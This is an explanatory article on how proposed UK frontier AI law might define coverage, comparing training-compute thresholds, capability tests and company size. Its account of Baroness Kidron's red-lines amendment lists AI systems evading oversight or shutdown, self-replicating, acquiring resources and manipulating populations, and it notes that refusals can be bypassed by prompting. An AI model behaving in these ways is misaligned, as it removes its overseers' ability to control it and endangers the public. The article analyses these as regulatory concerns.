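# Compute criteria in the United Kingdom's planned frontier AI legislation

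## Training compute, thresholds and how British law is made

Since 2024 the Labour Party has promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, which British ministers call frontier AI. Such a law needs a coverage criterion, meaning a fact about a model or the company behind it that triggers legal duties. One candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union and California already use it, but as of early December 2026 no UK statute or published government bill sets a compute threshold, which is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty, or a presumption that one applies, begins.

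Britain has no frontier AI law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report of 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country lacks a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests new models, is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced more use of AI in government cyber defence, plans for responding to serious incidents with AI agents, and possible changes to a cyber security bill in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to Parliament on 12 October. The statement does not mention a frontier AI bill or a compute threshold.

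Some academic papers have anticipated compute thresholds that British law does not contain. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) suggested that a "UK frontier AI Bill" might include a threshold, which was a reasonable guess at the time. *Beyond Training* (2026) goes further and describes Britain's emerging regulation as using benchmarks comparable to the EU's. That is wrong, at least as a description of the law, because Britain has no legal instrument that could contain such a benchmark.

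The nearest thing to AI legislation before Parliament is the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (the Cyber Bill), which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. The Cyber Bill sets a numerical threshold for data centres based on rated IT load, the electrical power available to the computing equipment. As introduced in November 2025, the threshold was 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner. It therefore depends on the capacity of the whole data centre, not on how much computation is used to train a particular model.

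An amendment from the peer Baroness Kidron, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let the communications regulator bring a data centre within scope "regardless of its rated IT load" if an incident there would probably have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. The argument over compute is similar, in that a numerical threshold is easy to apply but some people want a power to override it.

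AI came into the bill late. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the government's amendment on AI incidents to 19 October 2026. Smith (2026) says in a hostile opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that an AI developer could now fall within the bill as a critical supplier, one that a regulator designates because essential services depend on it. On that description, designation depends on who relies on the developer's model, not on the size of the training run. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described the bill as progressing through Parliament.

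### Counting training compute

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. (The same letters often stand for operations per second, which is a chip's speed. Here a FLOP figure is always a total.)

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the words and word fragments of its training text. For every token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's prediction of what comes next. That makes 2 FLOP per parameter. It then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so another 4. Hence the usual estimate:

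C = 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a bit over a third of California's 10^26. A British law would have covered this model if it used the EU's threshold, but not if it used California's.

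How much does a factor of ten matter? *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of training compute for frontier systems at roughly six months. At that pace the largest training runs cross the gap between the two lines in about 20 months, so choosing between the figures is largely a matter of choosing which year's models to start with. (Whether a large training run still marks out a dangerous model is a separate question, and a harder one.)

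Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network, and for these the formula counts only the active parameters. It gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with a trillion parameters that uses 40 billion of them per token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is well below the EU's threshold, even though the model has more than twice as many parameters as the Llama model.

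Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one actually performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The calculation requires logs that, in practice, only the developer has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on the compute figures that companies report and have no independent technical means of verifying them.

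A statute also has to define what counts as training. The formula covers only the main training run on text. Developers then refine the model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Both the EU and California add this later training to the total, so the legal figure can exceed the formula's result. Neither counts inference, the computing done each time someone uses the finished model. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* compares attaches any duty to inference.

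### Three jobs for a threshold

Compute thresholds can be very different sorts of rules, as the existing examples show, though people often argue about them as if they were all the same.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains such a model. A company that trains only models below this threshold has no duties as a frontier developer, however capable its models are.

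The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sets out, the model's provider must then assess and mitigate those risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the requirements for all general-purpose models. But the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

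A more modest use of a threshold is to trigger a notification. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Officials learned that a large model was coming, but the order did not require their approval for its release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, though some papers on compute governance, including *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, still list it as though it were in force.

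A threshold's legal role matters because any threshold will misclassify some models, and the role determines the consequences. Suppose a harmless model lands above the line. If the threshold defines which models the law covers, the developer carries the full duties until somebody changes the law. If it creates a presumption, the developer has the burden of rebutting it. If it only triggers notification, the developer has some paperwork to do. A dangerous model below the line escapes all three kinds of rule. The EU can still cover such a model only because the Commission has a separate power to designate models that fall below the threshold. A person can therefore sensibly oppose 10^26 as the boundary of a British law and support the same figure as the point at which a company must tell the government what it is training.

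*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* defends the threshold as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify systems that deserve more regulatory attention. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) likewise discusses the measure as an initial filter, and considers alternatives including capability evaluations, parameter counts and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw total for improvements in algorithms.

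Two other criteria are already in use. One is a capability test, under which the law's coverage depends on what evaluations show a model can do, such as find and exploit flaws in software. This is close to how the British government described frontier AI in 2023, and it measures what worries legislators much more directly than a count of operations does. But somebody has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and in Britain testing before release happens by agreement. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks working with the laboratories and the US government to retain AISI's access to models before their release.

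The remaining criterion is company size, usually measured by revenue. Accountants can establish it without examining a model, and it spares small firms and universities. Revenue alone would be a strange test for frontier AI, since many rich companies train no significant models and a small laboratory could train a worrying one. California therefore uses it in addition to a compute threshold. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million becomes a "large frontier developer" and takes on heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework.

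### How a promise becomes British law

Much of the British debate concerns documents that have no legal force and are easily confused. A manifesto is the programme on which a party fights an election. Courts cannot enforce it, but by convention the House of Lords does not vote down a bill at second reading if it carries out a manifesto promise. The King's Speech, which ministers write and the monarch reads out, opens each session of Parliament and lists the laws the government plans to introduce. A government can announce a policy in the speech and take years to produce the text of a law.

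The legislation will be a government bill, introduced by a minister, and such bills normally pass if the government has a Commons majority. In each House, the bill goes through a first reading (a formality), a second reading (a debate on the principle), a committee stage (line-by-line scrutiny), a report stage (further amendments) and a third reading. The two Houses then settle any differences over the text, and Royal Assent turns the bill into an Act.

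The Cyber Bill gives an idea of how long a bill can take. According to Digital Policy Alert, it was announced in the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, followed by a policy statement in April 2025, and introduced on 12 November 2025, almost sixteen months after the announcement. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a second reading in January 2026, a third reading on 16 June and committee sittings in the Lords in September. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments a year and twelve days after the bill was introduced. At the same speed, a frontier AI bill introduced tomorrow would reach that stage in mid-December 2027.

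Members outside the government can also introduce bills, called private member's bills, but most fail for lack of parliamentary time unless ministers help. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) proposed by the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, so the proposal has poor prospects.

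The other route for a backbencher, an MP who holds no government post, is to amend somebody else's bill. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Bill, NC12, proposed "last-resort powers" for ministers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. Such an amendment needs the government's consent or a rebellion by its own MPs. A government amendment usually passes, so its timing can be contentious. Smith complained that the AI clause in the Cyber Bill arrived at the last substantive stage for amendments, with perhaps one day for real scrutiny. Smith also called the move quiet, which is an exaggeration, because Narayan had told Parliament a week earlier that changes were under consideration. The complaint about time is stronger, because a clause introduced that late has missed the line-by-line committee work in both Houses.

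Legislators table probing amendments to make a minister explain the government's position rather than to change the law, and usually withdraw them after the debate. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes an example from an unrelated bill that lowers the voting age. Two peers proposed replacing 16 with 17 in order "to probe why 16 has been chosen". A compute figure in an amendment paper may serve the same purpose, so it is weak evidence that anyone expects it to become law.

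The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is a select committee of eleven members, seven of them Labour and none of them ministers. Its report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models. By custom the government replies to select committee reports within about two months, but it need not agree with them, and they do not change the law.

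Regulations change the law. They are secondary legislation, detailed rules that a minister makes under a power given by an Act. For the more important ones, the Act usually requires both Houses to approve a draft, which they can accept or reject but not normally amend. Parliament could write a compute threshold such as 10^26 into an Act, and would then need another Act to change it. It could instead leave the figure to regulations, which a minister could revise as training runs grow, so an Act with no threshold in it could still lead to one. The Cyber Bill's AI amendment also leaves detail for later, and Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow.

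## Defining frontier AI by what it can do

British ministers asked the public about compute before they had a definition of frontier AI. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. White papers set out policy proposals and often come before legislation, but ministers said they did not intend to legislate at first. The government left AI to existing regulators and gave them five general principles to apply, because it thought risk depends on how AI is used. A chatbot poses little danger when it summarises a long article but might pose a lot when it gives medical advice.

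Large language models fit this scheme badly, because one model can be used in a search engine, a medical device and a bank, and no single regulator covers all three. Ministers acknowledged this but thought it premature to regulate the models themselves, and suggested monitoring them instead. They wrote that training compute is much easier to assess than data or talent, and that monitoring it could involve a legal duty to report models "over a certain size". They added that the measure might become less useful if open-source development spread.

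The consultation's question F2 then asked whether people saw the measurement of compute as "a potential tool that could be considered" in governing foundation models. Foundation models are large models, including language models, that others can adapt to many tasks. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 response to the consultation of the same title, reports that half of respondents called compute an inadequate proxy for governance requirements. Many of them expected fast technical change to make any compute threshold outdated. Nearly half of respondents somewhat agreed that measuring compute would be useful, alongside other measures, for deciding whether a model should have to meet certain requirements.

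The second figure appears only in an annex. Opinion was closer to evenly split than the main text suggests, since it mentions only the half who objected and adds that some respondents would rather assess models by their capabilities and applications. The two groups may not have disagreed, because someone can think compute a poor basis for legal duties and still want it measured. Both figures are rough, as the government published only approximate proportions. It had 359 written submissions on the whole white paper after removing duplicates and blanks, and not everyone answered every question.

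UKRI TAS Hub, a publicly funded research programme on autonomous systems, was among those who agreed that compute was a potential tool. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues wanted to use compute for more than measurement. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, written for a separate review of Britain's computing needs, they urged the government to make companies report training runs above a very high threshold, and perhaps one day apply for a licence.

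### The Bletchley definition

The UK government settled on a definition of frontier AI in autumn 2023, for the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park. Its October discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, defined the term as very capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition does not mention compute or company size. The paper gave the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, and left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. It carried a disclaimer that it was not government policy, although the Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2023) called the same wording "the government's chosen definition".

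A capability definition directly addresses the worry that these models might help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, whereas a count of arithmetic operations is at best a clue to whether they could. It also still applies when techniques change. The discussion paper notes that a future frontier model might not be a language model, and cites research suggesting that, each year, better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP three years later. A compute threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP would miss the later model, but a capability test would catch it because it can do the same things as the earlier one.

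Developers and users can also improve a model after its main training. In 2023, the UK government listed methods including better prompts, tools such as web browsers, small amounts of specialised training data, and "scaffolds", software that lets a model plan a task and carry it out step by step. None of these needs much compute, so two models with identical training compute can differ a good deal in how much help they would give a criminal.

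At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that reused the definition and widened it. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) added "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A model that only designs proteins could qualify if it matched the capabilities of the most advanced models of its time. President Biden's executive order had addressed the same concern by setting a lower compute threshold for biological models. The signatories agreed that developers of frontier AI have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing and evaluations, but the declaration imposes no legal duties. In a separate UK government (2023) statement from the summit, leaders of several governments and of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind supported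 working together to test the next generation of models.

The definition's scope depends on which date "today's" refers to. If it means October 2023, when officials wrote the definition, the standard is roughly GPT-4, and the definition now covers many models that nobody considers frontier. If it means the day someone applies the definition, the standard rises whenever a laboratory releases a better model, even if ministers leave the text unchanged. A model that leads the field in January could then fall outside the definition when a rival overtakes it in June, although it is just as dangerous as before.

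For a summit, a definition that moves with the newest models is better than a fixed one. The government was choosing a subject for two days of talks, and no company would be fined based on whether its models met the definition. Countries as far apart as the United States and China could sign without agreeing on a numerical threshold, and the same wording would still apply to the newest models at the next summit.

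A relative definition is harder to use in a statute. A developer needs to know whether the law covers it, preferably before it spends money on a model, and under a relative definition the answer depends on its competitors' models. Some of the best of these may be unreleased, so the developer could not compare its own model with them. A court would also have to decide what "match" means when one model is better at programming and another at biology.

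Readers disagreed in 2023 about whether the definition covered the models behind ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). British officials had listed ChatGPT's models first among their examples, but Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research body, told policymakers that they did not qualify as frontier AI. The institute's version of the definition also required capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a definition is too unclear to carry penalties if readers can disagree about whether it covers such a well-known product.

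A legislature could set a standard that doesn't change as AI advances by naming the capabilities that worry it. Baroness Kidron tried that in 2026. The Conservative government had first looked for something it could measure.

### Compute as one of two proxies

By February 2024 UK ministers expected that every country would eventually legislate for highly capable general-purpose AI. Their consultation response began its argument with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool that another company built on a foreign developer's model. The developer trained the model on biased employment records, and the tool discriminates against a candidate. Equality law tends to hold the accountancy firm liable, although the firm did not build the model and may be badly placed to spot or correct the fault. A flaw in a widely used model can cause the same problem across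 sectors such as healthcare and recruitment, and many regulators struggle to enforce their existing rules against the developer.

Voluntary commitments filled some of the gap. Seven frontier companies had published their safety policies before the summit, at the technology secretary's request. But ministers noted that competition pushes companies to release more capable systems, and that voluntary arrangements become harder to run as more firms build such systems. They expected all countries to want "targeted mandatory interventions" eventually. In Britain, these could include rules on risk management, corporate governance and transparency about training data.

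The government would consider legislating only if it lacked confidence in voluntary measures and could not deal with the risks under existing law. It also wanted to be sure that binding rules would not unduly dampen innovation or competition. *UK AI policy developments and where next?* (2024), a review by the law firm A&O Shearman, fairly describes the response as recognising a long-term need for binding requirements without committing to introduce them. The firm also saw significant continuity in the approach of Labour, which had promised binding rules before taking office that July.

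Any such rules would have to pick out the small number of developers that ministers had in mind. The UK government's account of how to do this is probably still the fullest official British statement on compute. Its preliminary view was that officials could set the first thresholds by forecasting what models would be able to do, and could make those forecasts from two proxies, training compute and capability benchmarking. Benchmarking means assessing a model in particular risk areas where high capability would mean high risk. The government thought that the two proxies together could predict capabilities "reasonably well", at least for the time being. It wanted the thresholds to be "dynamic", so that they could change quickly as the technology advanced, and warned that it might need a range of them.

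That passage falls short of official support for a compute threshold. Replying to consultation respondents who criticised compute, ministers agreed that it was an imperfect proxy and said they were examining how to base the scope of any rules on capabilities "wherever possible". They allowed for "limited and careful use of proxies" where controls might have to start before anyone knew what a model could do. Capability remained the target, and compute was a way to guess at it early. The response contains no FLOP figure, and its list of questions for further work includes whether compute is a useful proxy "for now".

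Ministers also did not explain how to combine the two measures, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose the compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP, as in the EU. A hypothetical Model A used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but scores low on tests of dangerous capabilities, while a hypothetical Model B used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it, but scores high.

| Rule | Model A (large, harmless) | Model B (small, dangerous) |
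|---|---|---|
| Duties require high compute and a high test score | Not covered | Not covered |
| Duties require either one | Covered | Covered, if somebody tests it |
| High compute triggers a test, and the test score triggers duties | Tested, then released | Never tested |

The government's phrase "compound threshold" could describe any of these rules. The middle rule is the only one that covers Model B, but it works only if somebody tests models below the compute threshold, which is expensive if there are many of them. The last rule is cheaper and excludes Model A, but it uses compute to decide which models to test, so it misses every model that a compute threshold alone would miss.

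Ministers promised an update on these proposals by the end of 2024. The Conservatives lost office in July, and the unanswered questions passed to Labour.

### Baroness Kidron's red lines

A full capability rule reached Parliament in August 2026, as a proposed new clause for the Cyber Bill. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, tabled it with Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative. The clause, which UK Parliament lists under the title "Red lines on AI products and services", contains no compute figure. It would require certain AI products to "demonstrate they are not capable" of crossing seven lines. In plainer words, a product must not be able to:

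- evade human oversight or shutdown;
- copy or improve itself, or acquire computing power and other resources, without human direction and to a degree that endangers the data in a system;
- carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure by itself, or substantially speed them up;
- help hostile states or non-state groups develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for attacks on that infrastructure;
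- help terrorists and other hostile actors attack it by other means;
- deceive or manipulate populations at scale, or undermine confidence in the security of a network;
- compromise the security of data or of the services that depend on it in some other way.

AISI would have to assess and approve each product before anyone could make it available in the UK, which would turn a research body into something like a licensing authority. Kidron's explanatory statement presents the lines as "not a ceiling but a floor" for certain frontier AI products, and links them to an international call for AI red lines launched at the UN General Assembly. Ministers had already seen "an emerging consensus" in 2024 on the need to explore pre-release testing for the most powerful systems, including those that developers release openly.

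Fixed red lines solve the problem of the moving definition because they don't change when rivals improve. A developer also cannot escape them by training its model with little compute. Small companies could escape them because the Cyber Bill exempts small digital service providers, but another of Kidron's amendments would let AISI or the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, extend the bill to a small company whose service poses a risk out of proportion to its size.

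The drafting poses a problem for anyone who wants to copy it, because the clause applies only to "relevant digital services", a category built around online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. It was unclear whether this category includes chatbots, so the red lines might have applied to few AI products. Kidron and Clement-Jones tabled a separate amendment to probe this question.

Most of the lines also concern networks or infrastructure, presumably because an amendment has to fit the subject of the bill. The line on weapons covers help with weapons for attacks on critical infrastructure. As worded, it might permit help with a pathogen meant simply to kill people, which can't be what anyone intended. The first line forbids evading shutdown, but it also forbids "resisting any action" that compromises data, which security software is designed to do. The phrase closely follows the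 legal definition of network security and was probably a slip. A statute based on a list of capabilities depends much more on its wording than one based on a number.

Kidron tabled the clause for Grand Committee, where the Lords do not vote and a single objection stops an amendment, so in practice it was a probing amendment. Smith, a critic of the government's own AI clause of October, says that clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. A power to inspect and test is much weaker than a rule that no product may go on sale until AISI approves it.

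### The difficulty of testing for capabilities

Supporters of a capability test are right that risk depends on what a model can do, but nobody can know this before training. Developers can forecast from compute and data how well a model will predict the next word of a text, and average performance over many tasks also improves fairly predictably. In 2023, however, the UK government wrote that "we cannot currently reliably predict" which specific new abilities a model will gain from more compute and data, and that users often discovered them only after release. If legal duties begin only when a test reveals a dangerous capability, the law cannot require anything during training, such as protecting the unfinished model from theft.

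Kidron's clause avoids much of this difficulty because it applies at release, when there is a finished product to test. But it does not cover anything that happens earlier. A company's staff may use a powerful model internally for months, and a thief may copy it before any customer sees it. Parliament could instead order developers to test during training, but it could not use the test results to decide which developers the order should cover. Ministers accepted proxies for this case in 2024, and they seem right to have done so if duties are to start before release.

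Proof is a harder problem for Kidron's approach. When a model succeeds at a dangerous task, the testers know that it has the capability. When it fails, it may lack the capability, or the testers may have asked badly. Suppose they give a model 300 independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. They can then be 95% confident only that its true success rate is below about 1%. (The rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number of attempts.) If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

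1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

More failed attempts would lower the limit, but never to zero. The calculation also assumes that attackers use the same prompts and tools as the testers, when they have good reason to use different ones. Better scaffolds or a little extra training can give a model an ability that it did not show in the test. After AISI approved an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, users could do that extra training themselves and remove the safety features too.

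The UK government acknowledged this limit in 2024, when it wrote that AISI's evaluations would not designate any system as "safe" because "it is not clear that available techniques could justify such a definitive determination". Kidron's clause would require something very close to that determination for every product it covers. Testing methods may have improved since then, but it is still harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can.

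The word "capable" is also ambiguous. A model that finds security flaws for a program's maintainers can find the same flaws for an attacker, so the line on speeding up attacks, read literally, might keep the best programming models out of Britain. A developer would reply that its product refuses to help attackers and is therefore not capable of it in the relevant sense. The clause does not settle whether a refusal counts. British officials found in 2023 that users could often get round refusals just by prompting the model to respond affirmatively.

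Supporters of red lines can reasonably reply that the law rarely requires certainty. Regulators approve medicines without proof that no patient will suffer harm, and the company that wants to sell the drug has to produce the evidence. AISI could similarly publish the tests that a developer must run, with what tools and how many attempts, and state how low the success rate must be. Two of Kidron's red lines already contain the phrase "at a given level of confidence", although the clause does not set the level.

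This would make approval workable but more limited. Approval would mean only that a product had passed certain tests on a certain date, and ministers would have to avoid calling it proof of safety.

Parliament could also use capability tests without a licensing scheme, by attaching duties to a model once a test shows that it can do something dangerous. Testers can prove that a model has such a capability, and the company would have a clear event to respond to. But a developer that runs its own tests would have a reason not to look very hard, so AISI or another outside body would need to run or check them. Some dangerous models would still pass, but someone would at least have tested them, which a compute threshold alone does not require.

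## Labour's promise of binding rules and the delayed bill, 2024 to 2026

Labour's first proposal on frontier AI set a threshold based on capability rather than compute. On 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit closed, the party was still in opposition and Rishi Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate. According to LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), Labour would require companies to report before they trained models over "a certain capability threshold" and to carry out safety tests with independent oversight.

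A threshold applied before training would have had to depend on a forecast, and the obvious basis for that forecast is the planned amount of training compute. Labour did not say it would use this measure, and later accounts of its plans do not mention reporting before training.

By February 2024 Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, was promising a "statutory code" that would require AI companies to share safety test data with the government and AISI. UKTN's *King's Speech* explainer contrasts this with the Conservative approach, under which some developers gave AISI information voluntarily. PoliticsHome quotes Kyle as wanting a law to make "the Frontier AI labs" release their safety data. Such a duty begins after a company has tested its model and knows something about what it can do, so a compute threshold is much less necessary than it is for a duty to report before training.

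### The manifesto and the King's Speech of 2024

Labour's election manifesto, published on 13 June 2024, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The promise appears in the chapter on the economy, the Labour Party's *Kickstart economic growth*, in a sentence that also promises a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. It follows a plan for an office to help regulators approve new technology faster. Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) noted that nobody had confirmed which companies belonged to the handful. The chapter's closest reference to compute is a promise to remove planning barriers to new data centres.

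Labour won the July 2024 election and Keir Starmer became prime minister. In the King's Speech on 17 July, his government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models. This was weaker than the manifesto promise, because a government can seek to establish legislation without introducing any. The UK government's text, *The King's Speech 2024*, gives the names of planned bills in square brackets beside the promises they would carry out. It names the Employment Rights Bill beside the sentence before the AI promise, but no bill beside the AI promise itself.

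Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) counted more than 35 new bills in the programme and reported that the government had stopped short of proposing a specific AI law. Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* noted that the speech's briefing notes did not explain what such a law would contain. The description of who would be covered no longer mentioned a "handful" and replaced "companies" with "those working to develop" the models, which could include a university or a government laboratory.

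Neither text mentions training compute. A bill based on these two sentences could define "most powerful" in several ways, each covering a different set of companies.

The word "handful" suggests limiting the rules to a set number of companies. A statute could cover the five leading developers, for example, but somebody would have to rank them, and a company could escape its duties when a rival overtook it. Covering five companies also wouldn't achieve much if ten could build a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

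A compute threshold doesn't require ranking companies, but the number of companies it covers can grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, a developer using a sixteenth as much compute as the leader will reach the leader's present level in two years. A threshold that covered four companies in 2024 might therefore cover a dozen by 2026, unless ministers kept raising it. That would break Labour's promise if the party meant to regulate only a few companies, but not if it meant to regulate dangerous models and expected few companies to have them.

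A capability test fits the second of these meanings. It covers any company whose model can do certain things, no matter how many other companies' models can do them. It could also cover a start-up with twenty employees, which is hard to reconcile with a promise about a handful of companies.

Ministers could instead name the companies in regulations. The Conservative technology secretary did something similar informally in 2023, by asking seven frontier companies to publish their safety policies. Companies would know whether the rules applied to them, and ministers could add a newcomer without another Act. But a minister would need a reason for choosing one company over another, and a company that objected could ask a court whether the reason was rational. Compute might well return as one of the facts the minister has to consider.

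The manifesto also left unclear what the duties would apply to. It promised to regulate companies, but most of the risk comes from particular models. If a law followed the manifesto's wording closely, a covered company might owe the same duties for a small translation model as for its best one.

### Kyle's narrow bill

Kyle became technology secretary after the election and described the planned bill at a Financial Times conference on AI in November 2024. Under voluntary agreements dating from the Bletchley summit, companies let governments test their models before release. Tech Monitor reported that Kyle thought these agreements were working but that leading developers needed a legally binding element.

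The bill would make the agreements binding. It would also turn AISI, then part of Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run day to day. According to the trade magazine Computing, Kyle told technology companies that the bill would stick to two aims and would not become a "Christmas tree bill", to which everyone adds a favourite proposal.

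A bill that turns existing agreements into law would most obviously cover the companies that signed them. This would have suited a promise about a handful of companies, and Parliament would not have had to debate a FLOP threshold. But it would have been unfair, because developers that had refused to sign would have had no duties, while those that had signed could no longer have withdrawn. A lasting law would also have needed a general definition of what it covered. Tech Monitor described the bill's targets as advanced "frontier" models that generate text, images and videos, but many small models also generate these.

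At the conference, Kyle discussed computing power as something Britain needed more of, not as a way to decide which models a law should cover. He promised investment so that the country could develop its own AI models. He also defended the government's cancellation of an £800 million supercomputer at Edinburgh University, saying the Conservatives had never set aside money for it. He said the government could not provide the estimated £100 billion of computing infrastructure by itself and would have to work with private investors.

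### Postponed twice

Kyle had said the government would legislate in 2025 and present the bill in the session of Parliament then under way. In February 2025 City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* cited three Labour sources as saying that the bill would not appear before the summer. Ministers had expected it to be ready before Christmas but were now wary of discouraging investment, particularly from American technology companies.

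Accounts conflict on how far the bill had progressed. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* quotes one senior Labour source as saying there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like", and cites another who suggested that a bill had been prepared before Christmas. Both could be right if officials had drafted clauses that ministers had not yet agreed. In public, the government said only that it was refining its proposals and would consult on them "in due course".

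City AM and Computing both report that the bill would have made companies submit models to AISI for testing, and City AM specifies large language models. Taken literally, that would include thousands of models, most of them harmless. AISI could not have tested them all, so the bill needed a way to choose which to test. Neither article mentions a compute threshold or any other method. Computing also reports that the government was promoting compute through "AI Growth Zones", where companies could build data centres more quickly.

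In June 2025, Tech Monitor reported that the government had delayed the bill again, this time for at least a year. The bill would now come in the next session of Parliament, which sources thought might open with a King's Speech in May 2026. Unlike the February delay, this one was incompatible with what Kyle had said in November. Judging by surveys, voters had not asked for the delay. Tech Monitor cited research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 88% of the UK public wanted the government to be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks.

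The bill was also going to be broader, although Kyle had ruled out a Christmas tree bill, one with many separate measures added to it, only months earlier. Ministers were in dispute with the House of Lords over a plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opted out, and a government source told the Guardian that "we can use that vehicle to find a solution on copyright".

Adding copyright makes it harder to decide which companies the law should cover. A songwriter has much the same complaint whether a company used her songs to train a model with 10^22 FLOP or with 10^26, so a copyright rule has to cover small developers, whereas a duty to submit models for safety testing does not. The broader bill would therefore have needed either two definitions of a covered company or a single definition that fit copyright or safety testing poorly.

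By March 2026 ministers had also moved away from the original plan. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reported that the AI minister thought AISI needed no additional statutory powers, because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. The slow progress of the Cyber Bill suggests that the government could not regulate quickly.

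### The King's Speech of May 2026

The new session opened on 13 May 2026 without an AI bill. The King named more than 25 bills, but the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or repeat even the hedged promise of 2024. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence". Jones (2026), of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observed that digital policy no longer fitted neatly into bills labelled as digital policy.

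Two of the bills do affect AI. One is the Cyber Bill, which was already before Parliament. The other is the Regulating for Growth Bill, which some websites have mistaken for the law that Labour promised. AI Tech Connect, a site aimed at people who build AI products, calls it the country's first statutory AI framework since the 2023 white paper. The site lists frontier-model safety among the subjects covered, says that secondary legislation will define "frontier", and advises developers to begin preparing their safety documents. (It also puts the King's Speech on the wrong day.)

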